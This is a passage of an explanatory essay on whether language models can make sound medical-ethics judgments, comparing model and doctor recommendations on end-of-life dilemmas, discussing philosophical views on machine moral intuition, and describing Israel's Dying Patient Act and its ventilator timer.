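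Each model also answered each question only once. Language models' answers usually vary a little when a question is repeated, so some of the contradictions might have appeared even if the question hadn't changed. Still, neither of Llama's answers told the child whether to lie, which may be a bigger problem than the contradiction for someone at the bedside.

### Doctors and models on the same dilemmas

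Chandak and colleagues gave 12 leading models and 25 American doctors the same 50 dilemmas. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas, and doctors reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited nearly half of the remaining 50. Each dilemma offers two options that a reasonable doctor could recommend.

One case resembles Ruth's. A baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She may survive with serious disabilities, but nobody can yet tell how serious. Her parents want every treatment, while several of her clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The doctor must either insert a new line and continue treatment, or remove the breathing tube that day and keep her comfortable.

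The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. By contrast, when the researchers asked every question ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models' answers were no more likely to vary on cases that divided the doctors. Even when the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of answers recommended one.

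These results do not show that models are more consistent than doctors, because each doctor answered only once and some might have answered differently a second time. It is fairer to compare how much models differ from one another with how much doctors do. By the researchers' measure of values, the two groups varied by about the same amount.

A model's consistency still matters if a hospital uses only one. Suppose 55 of 100 doctors would continue treatment in a certain case and 45 would stop. Patients in that situation now get different advice depending on who is on duty. With one model, they would all get the same advice. That would remove an unfair element of chance, since every doctor in the study read the same facts and wishes. But everyone's advice would also lean strongly the same way, and a family that disagreed couldn't get a second opinion by asking the model again.

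To find out what each model valued, the researchers labelled whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect four principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). They scored these labels +1, −1 and 0, then looked for the weights that best explained the model's choices. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates the duty to avoid harm, while the other does the reverse. The first option is 2 points ahead on autonomy and 2 behind on avoiding harm. If a model's weights are 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for avoiding harm, the result is (2 × 1) − (2 × 0.5) = 1, which the researchers' formula converts into a 73% chance that the model picks the first option. The researchers then turned the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

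As a group, the doctors gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the doctors' overall profile than most individual doctors were. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6.1 to 12.8%. In July 2026, the researchers repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave autonomy 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's share, which brought it just within the doctors' range. Its recommendations also differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, so a hospital that had approved the old version would need to test the new one.

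These percentages depend on the labels, much as the Andersons' rule depended on how they scored each patient. When eight doctors labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels, and half the models had a different top value under the new labels. The ranking of models by their distance from the doctors changed less. The doctors were also volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, who may care more about autonomy than doctors elsewhere.

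Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared models only with one another. They gave five models 60 very short cases and asked whether a proposed action was acceptable. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average, compared with about 54% expected by chance. Meta's small Llama-3-8B rated the action acceptable in 16.7% of its answers, and the other models did so in about 40%. The models' stated confidence poorly predicted how consistent their answers were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro typically stated 95% confidence but changed its answer to 10% of the cases over three runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stated 75% and never changed an answer.

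This test has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show which model was closer to good practice. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that models favoured equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient, but its researchers have not yet asked ethicists and specialists about the same cases.

A hospital could instead train a model on its own doctors' decisions. For *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, 36 intensive care doctors considered 25 invented patients and chose whether to continue life support, try it for another week or withdraw it. The researchers fitted a statistical model with 12 factors to these choices. A doctor can use it to see what her colleagues would probably decide and how much each factor counts. Age and the patient's values were among the most important. The model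 is much easier to inspect than a language model, but it can only predict what these doctors would do, including any undue weight they give to age.

### Changes in wording and order

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting to particular phrases. They rewrote the morally important sentences in each case, changing between 20% and 100% of the words but keeping the meaning, and tested three models on the rewritten cases. Recommendations changed less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original case. When they reversed the meaning of a sentence, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, recommendations changed 23% of the time.

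So the models responded more to meaning than to wording. The 23% figure is harder to judge. A model that recommended a treatment against the patient's wishes should not switch when her wishes are changed to match the recommendation. But a model that ignored patients' wishes would also rarely switch. The doctors did not judge the reversed versions, so there is no human figure for comparison.

The researchers randomized the order of the two options when they built the cases, which stops a preference for the first option from distorting the overall results. But each model was apparently given each case in the same order all ten times, so some of its consistency could come from such a preference. Repeating the cases with the options swapped would be an easy way to check.

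Models do worse when a case closely resembles a famous one. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) describes a study in which researchers altered well-known medical ethics scenarios. The models, including OpenAI's o1, sometimes missed the change and usually gave the answer to the original version. Such mistakes could be dangerous in a hospital. Ruth's case resembles many published ones in which the family wants to continue treatment and the doctors want to stop, but her husband is unsure what she would want and her doctors have agreed to wait.

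*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers to questions about end-of-life care showed bias related to ethnicity, age or diagnosis. The affected subjects included pain relief and where people would want to die. The researchers designed the questions to provoke bias, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

### Language and culture

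Ruth's husband might get a different answer if he asked in another language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) had models explain their moral decisions in several languages and scored each sentence with a dictionary of moral words. The explanations differed most towards the end, where moral words became much rarer in Arabic, Spanish and especially Russian. Some of this difference may come from the dictionary, which may not work equally well in every language. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such research, also reports that models' judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

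Models also underestimate how much countries disagree. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral ratings with those in international surveys. On euthanasia, the variance between countries was four to 21 times as large in the World Values Survey as in the models' ratings. The models generally treated contested practices as more acceptable than the people surveyed did, and larger models did no better. A model used by a family from a country where most people oppose euthanasia could easily present a liberal Western view as universal.

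### Moral competence or familiar patterns

This evidence could mean that language models have learned a general ability to judge moral situations. That would explain why Delphi adjusted its verdicts well to 259 new situations, and why Chandak's models mostly kept their recommendations when every word of an important sentence changed. Either would be hard to do by matching phrases alone.

The other interpretation is that models reproduce familiar patterns, which fail when a case only looks ordinary. This would explain why Delphi could judge a monstrous act acceptable if it was given a pleasant purpose, and why later models gave the standard answer to textbook cases that had been altered. It also fits the differences between languages, since the training data contains far more moral argument in some languages than in others.

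Several of the most impressive results fit either of these readings. A model could match 92.8% of crowdworkers' verdicts in either way, because most cases are ordinary. A fixed habit would also likely produce the same answer ten times.

The evidence suggests that current models can usually tell what a described case is about and which considerations matter, but are less reliable when one unusual detail should change the answer. Some of the evidence of failure comes from small or older models, so the newest ones may do better, but the tests differ too much to show a trend.

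A better test would use unpublished cases from hospital ethics committees, so that no model could have learned the answers. Researchers would change one detail in each case, such as whether the patient's remark was about wheelchairs or confusion. They would give both versions to clinicians and models, in several languages and with the options in both orders. If the models changed their recommendations where the clinicians did, and rarely anywhere else, it would be hard to argue that the models were only repeating familiar answers.

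## Whether a learned judgment is a moral intuition

Suppose Ruth's four weeks are over, and her husband has agreed to let the doctors stop the ventilator that afternoon. A nurse with 20 years in intensive care comes on shift, reads the plan, looks at Ruth and her husband, and thinks at once that the ventilator should stay on for now. The hospital also has a model trained on thousands of earlier cases, and it gives the same recommendation based on much of the same information. The nurse can't explain why, beyond saying that stopping today isn't right, and the model produces only a score.

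If the nurse wants to wait because she has a hunch that Ruth is about to improve, her hunch is a forecast. But suppose she would still want to wait if she knew that Ruth would never improve, and the model's recommendation would not change either. Then the nurse has a moral intuition, which she reached without conscious reasoning. The model did no conscious reasoning either, but the same is true of a thermostat, so it is unclear whether the model's output is a judgment at all. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the place where "thought becomes practical". Someone who judges an act to be wrong normally has a belief about it and some inclination to prevent it.

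Some people would deny that the model has an intuition because it merely picked up its answer from data. Others would deny it because they think making a moral judgment requires feelings and a stake in what happens to Ruth, and that the model has neither.

### How people acquire moral intuitions

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks the core of the nurse's moral sense is innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky inferred that children are born knowing roughly what a grammar can look like, because they learn to speak grammatically from patchy examples. Mikhail makes the same inference about morality. His main evidence is the trolley problem. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. One person dies and five live in both cases. People of different ages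 and nationalities tend to give the same pair of answers, and few can state a principle that explains both. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously distinguish what an agent does as a means from what is only a side effect, then apply rules much like those in the law of battery.

This is a good explanation of why people cannot state the rule they follow. It is weaker as evidence that the rule is innate, because people who agree may have had similar experiences.

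The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children could learn such distinctions by ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose a hidden die has either four sides or ten, and five rolls all come up 4 or lower. A ten-sided die would do this only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the die probably has four sides. A trainee nurse could learn a moral rule the same way. Suppose she hears colleagues criticised five times for stopping a treatment without the family's agreement, and never for failing to start one. If the rule covered both, and both lapses were equally common and equally likely to draw criticism, the chance that all five criticisms would be for stopping is 1 in 32. She could reasonably conclude that the rule covers only stopping. She might also come to feel that stopping is worse without doing the calculation.

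Nichols and his colleagues tested this by teaching adults invented rules through examples of people breaking them. Participants inferred a rule against doing something when every example showed someone doing it, and a broader rule when some examples showed someone letting it happen. The researchers also found that, in transcripts of adults talking to children, corrections overwhelmingly concerned things people did. None of this proves that children learn real moral rules this way. A learner also has to have the candidate rules in mind before she can compare them, and Mikhail could say that those rules are innate.

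The psychologist Jonathan Haidt focuses more on what intuitions do once people have them. In his "social intuitionism", a quick feeling produces the judgment, reasoning follows mostly to defend it, and people change their minds mostly because of other people. He thinks that evolution makes some moral concerns easy to learn and that culture then shapes them. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding". He and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many students condemned this, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, and kept their judgment when they ran out of reasons. But Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people who hear this story do not believe the act would be harmless, so they did have a reason to condemn it.

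The nurse sounds dumbfounded too, and a doctor who had read Haidt might discount her view. The philosopher Peter Railton would take her more seriously. He thinks intuitions are often a trained sensitivity to a situation, like an experienced driver's urge to slow down before she has noticed why. He relies on research showing that the brains of rats and monkeys estimate how likely and how large a reward is, and correct these estimates when the result is a surprise. He argues that human emotions do similar work in social life. Railton compares Haidt's siblings to a pair who play Russian roulette and come away unhurt. The good outcome doesn't show that anyone was foolish to condemn the risk. On his account, the nurse may have heard dozens of exhausted relatives agree in the tone that Ruth's husband used, and seen some of them regret it.

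Railton's account supports an intuition only if experience could have corrected it. A driver finds out within seconds whether she braked too late, but intensive care staff seldom learn what happened to their patients, let alone the patients' families. Also, animal experiments on reward show animals learning what is good for them, which is quite different from learning what is right.

### Why being learned does not disqualify the model

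No one is born with an intuition about ventilators, however much of morality is innate, because ventilators are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If Mikhail is right, the nurse started with general rules about harm and intention, but she learned on the wards what counts as agreement and what happens when a tube comes out. If Nichols or Railton is right, she learned much more. So the complaint that the model "only learned it from examples" applies to her as well. If only the innate part of morality counted as intuition, she would have no intuition about Ruth.

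She and the model did learn differently. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes two ways people learn norms. Infants notice what people usually do, then watch how others react when someone does otherwise. They learn from the severity of the reaction whether the norm is a strict rule or a convenience. People also learn norms by being told them, and they accept what they are told partly because they badly want approval and fear exclusion. Malle thinks robots could learn in both ways. Since a robot won't spend years growing up in a family, he suggests showing it film and television, with people helping to label what it sees.

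A model trained this way would never have minded being told off. It might also have a distorted picture of hospitals, because television dramas contain more shouting and more recoveries than real wards do. These are good reasons to doubt its reliability, as are the mistakes language models made on altered textbook cases. But a nurse who trained on a ward where nobody listened to families would have had a distorted education too, and people would still say she had moral intuitions, though bad ones.

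### Acting for the right reasons

Much of the argument about what moral judgment requires comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to such weapons partly because they think nobody can reduce moral judgment to the complete list of rules a programmer would need. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle the list, there would be cases in which following it mechanically seemed wrong. John Danaher replies in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that machine learning does not need the list, because the programmer only has to tell the computer how to find patterns in sample cases. The model in Ruth's hospital has no written rule about reluctant husbands,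 but it could have picked up a pattern involving them.

Purves and colleagues have another objection that would hold even if a machine always chose correctly. They think that whoever makes a decision about life and death should act for the right reasons, and that a machine acts for no reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but does not care that they are legitimate. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers. Similarly, a doctor who keeps Ruth on the ventilator only because he is afraid of being sued may be making the right decision, but he deserves no credit for it.

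The nurse may pass this test even though she cannot give a reason, because people can act for a reason without being able to state it. Nomy Arpaly, a philosopher whose work Véliz discusses in *Moral zombies* (2021), holds that people deserve moral praise when they act for the reasons that make the act right. The nurse passes if she is responding to the husband's reluctance, but fails if she is responding to Ruth's resemblance to her own sister. She may not know which it is.

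A hospital could more easily find out what the model is responding to, because staff could change one detail of the case and run it again. If the recommendation changes when the husband agrees wholeheartedly, but not when Ruth has a different insurer, the model is at least responding to the right fact. A model trained on American records, in which withdrawal varied with insurance, could easily fail this test.

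Purves and colleagues would say that taking a fact as a reason requires more than responding to it. It also requires an attitude, such as believing that the fact counts in favour of waiting. Someone can have this attitude without consciously thinking of the reason. A nurse who is thinking about breakfast may still reconnect a loose tube because Ruth needs to breathe. Perhaps having the attitude means that she would recognise the reason if someone pointed it out. Ruth's nurse might recognise her reason for waiting when a colleague mentions how the husband looked. A language model could also agree when someone suggested the reason, but its agreement would prove little, because it might have accepted any plausible suggestion. If Haidt is right, the nurse might also have accepted any plausible suggestion, so her agreement would prove little too.

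Philosophical Disquisitions weighs acting for the right reasons against getting the answer right by comparing a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment but, through slowness and error, picks a wrong target 20% of the time. The machine has no moral reasons but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the extra 15 wrong deaths per hundred by pointing to the soldier's good motives. Purves and colleagues partly agree. They claim that the lack of right reasons always counts against using a machine, but accept that enough other benefits could outweigh it.

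Real people also act for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. The model will never want Ruth's bed for a friend's mother. But if it learned from doctors with such motives, it could reproduce the effects of those motives without having them.

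### Whether a judgment needs feeling

Véliz thinks machines cannot act for moral reasons because they feel nothing. She adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving. Similarly, a program might contain a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each, but Véliz thinks nothing on the list matters to the program. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. People imagine what an act would do to someone, flinch or feel glad, and that reaction guides them.

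The nurse has bodily and emotional experience that the model lacks. She has been out of breath and has probably lost someone, and she can draw on both experiences when she looks at Ruth's husband. In van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), Steve Torrance and Ron Chrisley argue that consciousness plays a key part in clinical expertise, including empathy and the ability to imagine new courses of action. They suggest that an ethical medical machine should at least model the relevant aspects of consciousness.

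Suppose the nurse is burnt out. She has felt nothing for a patient in two years, but she still sees at once that the ventilator should stay on, and she is still usually right. It would be strange to say she stopped making moral judgments when she stopped feeling. Véliz could answer that the nurse remembers what suffering is like, and that her judgments rely on that memory.

That answer does not work for a colleague who has had little empathy all his life. He learned from books and from watching others that families need time, and he gives them time because he thinks he owes it to them. Véliz sometimes sets a standard that he meets. She says that nobody needs to have given birth to sympathise with a woman in labour, and that a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough to be a competent moral agent. But psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, and she says they cannot appreciate morality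 because they lack emotions such as remorse and sympathy. If moral emotions are required, her standard may also exclude the colleague, although he judges better than many warmer people.

The evidence about psychopaths does not settle whether moral knowledge requires feeling. Purves and colleagues, who share her view of psychopaths, acknowledge that the data also fit the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. If so, a person can know what is right without feeling anything about it, and feeling matters because it moves the person to act. A model could then have moral knowledge without the motive to act on it, and that knowledge may be all the hospital needs from a system that only advises.

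Feelings can also mislead people. A nurse who has just lost her own mother may want to keep Ruth on the ventilator for reasons unrelated to Ruth. In his Robohub article, Malle says robots have an advantage because anger, envy and fear will not distort their judgments.

Véliz's more practical worry is that a machine without feeling can follow only substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it to avoid making people cry, which usually works but gives the wrong answer about vaccinating children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines but will never foresee every case. This is a serious risk for any model that learns from records, because records contain signatures and diagnoses but very little about how reluctantly someone signed. However, tests can show whether the substitutes are good enough, and a failure would show that the model judges badly, not that it lacks feeling.

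### Whether moral advice needs a life behind it

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes an imagined case close to Ruth's. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. With aggressive treatment he will probably live another decade in worse health. Without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He follows the app's advice and sleeps well.

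Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow, because a moral decision belongs to a particular person. If Adam later thinks he chose wrongly, he cannot pass his remorse to the app. Nobody would have minded if he had used an app to work out his mortgage payments, because it makes no difference who does that sum.

This seems right about Adam, but he would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the ethicists themselves and done whatever they told him. His mistake was to stop thinking, which people can also do when their advisers are human.

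Sparrow also makes an argument about the machine itself. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he says that moral advice gets its weight partly from the life of the person who gives it. A sentence that is profound coming from someone who has faced the decision herself can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse, he argues, so it cannot stand behind its words, and its advice is worth no more than a book's. He thinks people could credit a machine with remorse only if it had a body and face expressive enough for them to tell real remorse from pretence.

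Ruth's nurse has this kind of authority. If she tells the husband there is no hurry, he knows she has sat with many families and will have to live with her advice if it is bad. A newly qualified nurse of 22 might say the same thing, and be right, without having lived through anything similar. The husband might reasonably give her words less weight if he had no other evidence that her judgment was good. If he knew she was nearly always right, her youth would matter much less. This suggests that a life history is often evidence of good judgment but not always part of it.

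The requirement for an expressive face also raises a problem about people with Möbius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth. They cannot move most of their facial muscles, but they feel remorse like anyone else, and others recognise it from what they say and how they try to put things right. Sparrow could reply that they still have voices, bodies and lives among other people. But if conduct over many years can establish that remorse is real, he needs another reason to rule out a machine that behaved similarly. His better reason is that nothing in a current machine's existence could go badly for it, so it is hard to say how guilt could harm the machine the way guilt can ruin a nurse's life.

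### Functionalist replies

Functionalists think that whether something is a moral agent depends on how it deals with moral situations, not on what it is made of or what it feels. Some of them also think that moral agency comes in degrees or kinds. Véliz sets out the philosopher James Moor's distinction between four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent has ethics built into its design, as a cash machine does. An explicit ethical agent can identify an ethical problem and work out an answer. A full ethical agent can also do this, and has consciousness, intentions and free will. In Moor's scheme, a model could make moral decisions as an explicit agent without being a full one. Véliz denies this, because she thinks nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without feeling.

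Misselhorn, in *Machine Ethics in Care*, defends a position between these. She argues that a machine could represent a moral situation and choose between options by moral criteria, much as a chess program represents the board and chooses good moves. She calls this functional moral agency. She adds that this agency depends on human practice, just as a chatbot's sentence about apples has meaning only because people use those words to talk about apples. Such an agent also applies the norms it was given without questioning them. The Andersons' program, which scored harm and autonomy, fits her description better than the model in Ruth's hospital, because nobody knows whether anything in that model corresponds to harm or autonomy.

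Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further and defend what they call "mind-less morality". They count a machine as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence, can adapt, and can cause moral good or harm. They separate accountability, which means being the source of the good or harm, from responsibility, which also requires the right kind of intentions. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, even if it thinks it is playing a game. Similarly, a hospital could identify the model as the source of a bad recommendation and retrain it or shut it down, without supposing it meant any harm.

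Véliz objects that a tornado also acts without human help. But Floridi and Sanders can exclude tornadoes, because a tornado does not adapt to its surroundings. She also objects that calling something a moral agent just means that people can praise or blame it. The two sides disagree less here than they appear to, because neither thinks the machine is responsible in the full sense. They differ over whether something that is not responsible should be called a moral agent.

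In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat the matter as an engineering problem. They aim for "functional morality", in which a machine can itself assess some of the moral features of a situation, and they think engineers can work towards it without a settled theory of consciousness. They allow that a machine may need something like emotions or social skills to do this well. If so, machines without them should do worse on difficult cases.

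Functionalism also has trouble with a human case. A nurse might despise her patients but treat them impeccably for 20 years because she wants a good pension. Her record would be as good as that of a nurse who cares. A functionalist can reply that it also matters how each nurse would behave if she were sure nobody would find out. The two nurses differ in this, and the difference does not depend on detecting a feeling. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for people and for machines.

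### What depends on the answer

Ruth's doctors can test whether the model is reliable by comparing its answers with those of experienced clinicians on the same cases. They don't have to settle first whether its judgments are moral intuitions, and if the model does badly, it makes no difference whether they are.

They also don't have to settle that question to decide what to do that afternoon. Keeping the ventilator on for another day does little harm compared with stopping it wrongly, so an unexplained judgment from either the nurse or the model is a good enough reason to talk to the husband again. If the nurse's advice and the model's output had both been to switch it off, without a reason, nobody should have acted on that alone. Misselhorn thinks that people must be able to see the moral basis of a machine's decisions in care, partly because they cannot easily predict what a system that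 learns will do next. The nurse gave no reason either, but her colleagues can at least keep asking her questions.

Blame is different because its point depends partly on who or what is being blamed. If the hospital stops treatment too soon and the nurse says nothing, Ruth's husband can be angry with the nurse, and she can be ashamed and apologise. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that useful military robots would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A model that did so might make fewer mistakes afterwards. But if Véliz is right, its apology would be only words, and the husband would need one from a person.

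The answer also affects how far he should trust the model. He can rely on a heart monitor for the one thing it measures, but he trusts the nurse to notice things nobody told her to look for, because she cares what happens to Ruth. If the model cares about nothing, he has no reason to trust it outside the kinds of cases used to test it.

Ruth's husband may also care who decides that her treatment should end. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that many people find the idea of a machine killing a person grotesque, although critics have struggled to say why it should matter to the victim who or what did it. Ruth would die in the same way whether a person or a machine made the decision. Her husband might still want it to come from someone who understands what he is losing, and a more accurate model would not give him that.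 Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, argues that societies have to choose whether to treat machines as moral agents, because nobody is going to discover the answer. If so, a hospital can reasonably take wishes like his into account and leave it to the nurse to tell him that there is no hurry.

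## Israel's ventilator timer and other devices that carry out the last step

Israeli law forbids doctors from switching off a dying patient's ventilator, even if the patient asks them to. But if the ventilator has already stopped, they may sometimes leave it off. The committee that drafted the law therefore proposed fitting ventilators with a timer. The timer would only carry out a decision made by people, by stopping the ventilator at a set hour unless somebody reset it.

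### The Dying Patient Act

Before the law, Israeli courts had sometimes allowed doctors to withdraw ventilation. *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) describes the case of Itay Arad, who had ALS, which gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. In 1996, a court agreed that doctors could take him off a ventilator once he could no longer live without constant support, and they did so two years later. Some ultra-Orthodox members of parliament thought such rulings went too far. In 2000, a health minister from an ultra-Orthodox party appointed Avraham Steinberg, a doctor and rabbi, to lead a committee on a new law.

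The committee's 59 members worked for nearly two years in groups on medicine, philosophy, law and Jewish religious law. Halperin (2008) lists their decisions in *מערכת הבקרה ("טיימר") להפיכת הנשמה לטיפול רפואי מחזורי*, an account of the plans for the timer. All the members accepted that doctors must never actively kill a patient, and that leaving a treatment off after it has stopped can count as withholding it. Only a majority supported the ban on disconnecting patients from ventilators. Parliament passed the law in December 2005 by 22 votes to three, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes euthanasia bill*.

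*The Dying Patient Law, 2005*, usually called the Dying Patient Act, covers people with an incurable condition whose doctor expects them to live no more than six months even with treatment. The law presumes that they want to live. A patient with capacity can overturn this presumption by saying that she does not want her life prolonged. For a patient without capacity, doctors rely on an advance directive, a representative she appointed or an ethics committee's decision. If none of these exists, the doctor in charge decides, taking into account any explicit statement about her wishes from someone close to her. A patient without capacity must also be suffering significantly before doctors may refrain from prolonging her life.

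The Act treats ventilators differently from dialysis because dialysis comes in sessions, while a ventilator runs without a break. Doctors may choose not to start the next dialysis session, but they may not stop "continuous" treatment if the patient could die as a result. However, the Act's definition of cyclical treatment also includes treatment that is continuous by nature if staff have planned in advance, with suitable technology, to give it in cycles. This allows a ventilator on a timer to count as cyclical treatment.

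None of this would help Ruth's husband. Her doctors expect her to survive with severe disability, so she is not a dying patient under the Act, and her one remark about a nursing home is hardly an explicit wish. According to *Advance Directives in Israel*, courts have generally kept to the Act's limits even for patients who don't meet its definition of dying.

### One cycle of the timer

The idea is older than the Act. Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, traces it to 1978, when the manager of a religious hospital suggested it to the hospital's rabbi. Many religious Jews already used timers to control lights on the Sabbath, when they may not operate switches themselves. The rabbi approved, but nobody built the device.

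*Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, Siegel-Itzkovich's Jerusalem Post report from about 2013, describes a ventilator timer with a 24-hour cycle and a warning after 12 hours. Suppose a patient named Yosef has an incurable lung disease and three months to live, and can still make his own medical decisions. He agrees to go on a ventilator with a timer at noon on Monday.

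| Time | What the timer does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Starts counting | Yosef accepts ventilation, and his doctor starts it |
| Monday, midnight | Sets off a light or an alarm | Staff find out whether Yosef wants another cycle |
| Until Tuesday, noon | Keeps counting | Yosef or his representative can ask for an extension at any time |
| Tuesday, noon | Stops the ventilator if nobody has renewed it | If Yosef has refused more treatment, staff leave it off and keep him comfortable |

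The timer makes no decisions, so it would stop the ventilator at noon even if Yosef had changed his mind and nobody had heard. Somebody therefore has to check at every alarm. The Washington Times (2005) reported that staff would normally override the alarm and keep the ventilator running, and would let it stop only under strict conditions, including consent from the patient or a legal guardian.

Halperin chaired a second committee, which worked out the details and chose a much longer cycle. The first period would last one to three months, so that patients could get used to the ventilator before deciding whether to stop. Warnings would come one to two weeks, 24 hours and two hours before the period ended, and an alarm would sound as the ventilator stopped. Anyone setting a new period would have to confirm the choice twice. A psychiatrist would have to approve any decision that meant the patient's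 death, and staff would have to record it in advance. In an emergency, staff could extend the treatment first and do the paperwork later.

Longer timer cycles also give staff fewer chances to forget a renewal. With a 24-hour cycle, 100 patients who each spend 90 days on a ventilator need about 9,000 renewals. If staff missed one in 3,000 despite the alarms, three ventilators would stop by mistake.

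The patient might not die when the time ran out. In Halperin's design, the machine would keep supplying just enough pressure to offset the resistance of its own tubing, so that being attached to it would not hasten death. Some patients would then breathe by themselves, at least for a while. Barilan recalls Karen Ann Quinlan, an American who lived for nine years after coming off her ventilator, although her doctors had sworn in court that she would die without it.

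### Whether the timer turns an act into an omission

Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who served on the 59-member committee, uses Jewish religious law to defend the timer. Ravitsky (2005) explains in *Timers on ventilators* that the religious literature compares a dying person to a flickering candle that nobody may touch. On this view, switching off a ventilator is wrong because a person intervenes to end a life, even if the patient's death at that moment would not be a bad thing. If Yosef is dying, is suffering and has refused more treatment, his doctors may let him die but may not cause his death. Once the timer has stopped the ventilator, they only have to leave it off, which is an omission.

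Ravitsky answers the charge that using the timer is trickery by comparing it to a trial in which the court has only tainted evidence against a guilty man. Convicting him would be the right result, but the court may not reach it with that evidence. If prosecutors then found untainted evidence, nobody would accuse them of cheating. The comparison works only if using the timer is a different kind of conduct from switching off the ventilator.

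That is open to doubt, because somebody sets the timer. A man who sets a bomb to go off at noon cannot claim at noon that he is doing nothing. A defender could answer that the bomber starts something harmful, while Yosef's doctor gives him a day of breathing he would not otherwise have had, and that a doctor who does not renew the treatment stops helping but takes nothing away. This may be why the committee's majority accepted a temporary connection only if staff chose the stopping time before connecting the patient.

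The answer is less convincing for someone who has already spent months on an ordinary ventilator. Fitting a timer then turns open-ended treatment into treatment that will end the next day, which looks very much like switching the ventilator off with a day's delay.

Calling the last step an omission does not make it permissible, even when staff fit the timer at the start. If they heard the alarm, knew that Yosef wanted to live and let the ventilator stop anyway, they would be as guilty as if they had pulled out the plug. If he has instead refused ventilation, his refusal permits them to leave the ventilator off, but then it is hard to see why the same refusal would not also permit them to switch it off.

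Not every authority on Jewish law thought the timer necessary. *Advance Directives in Israel* reports that in a 1993 case, Justice Elon of Israel's Supreme Court interpreted Jewish law as permitting, in principle, the withdrawal of a ventilator from a suffering patient.

### Whether withdrawing and withholding are equal

Most Western bioethicists and courts see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and withholding it. Beauchamp and Childress, whose principles the Andersons' program used, call the distinction "morally irrelevant and potentially dangerous" (quoted in Gilbar and Karako-Eyal, 2017, *Making Decisions about Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life*).

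A ban on switching off ventilators could shorten the lives it is meant to protect. In Barilan's example, Roger, who is 60 and has a degenerative disease, would like to try a ventilator if he could stop later. If he thinks he could never get off it, he may refuse it and die sooner than he needed to. Ravitsky, who wants to keep the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment, has the same worry, and adds that doctors might hesitate to start ventilation in an emergency if they could not stop it afterwards. A timer would remove both problems, but so would permission to switch the ventilator off.

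People who think the two are equal disagree about why. Andrew McGee argues that when a doctor withdraws a ventilator, the disease causes the patient's death, not the doctor, who only removes what was holding the disease back. Franklin Miller, Robert Truog and Dan Brock call this a moral fiction. They argue that if a patient could have gone on living with the ventilator, turning it off kills him, and his valid refusal justifies doing so. They conclude that the patient and the doctor share responsibility for the death.

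Miller and his colleagues seem to be right that switching off a ventilator causes the patient's death. If a greedy heir switched off Yosef's ventilator, nobody would accept that the disease had killed him. A doctor who switches it off performs the same physical act, so the difference between the two must lie in what Yosef wanted and what the doctor owed him.

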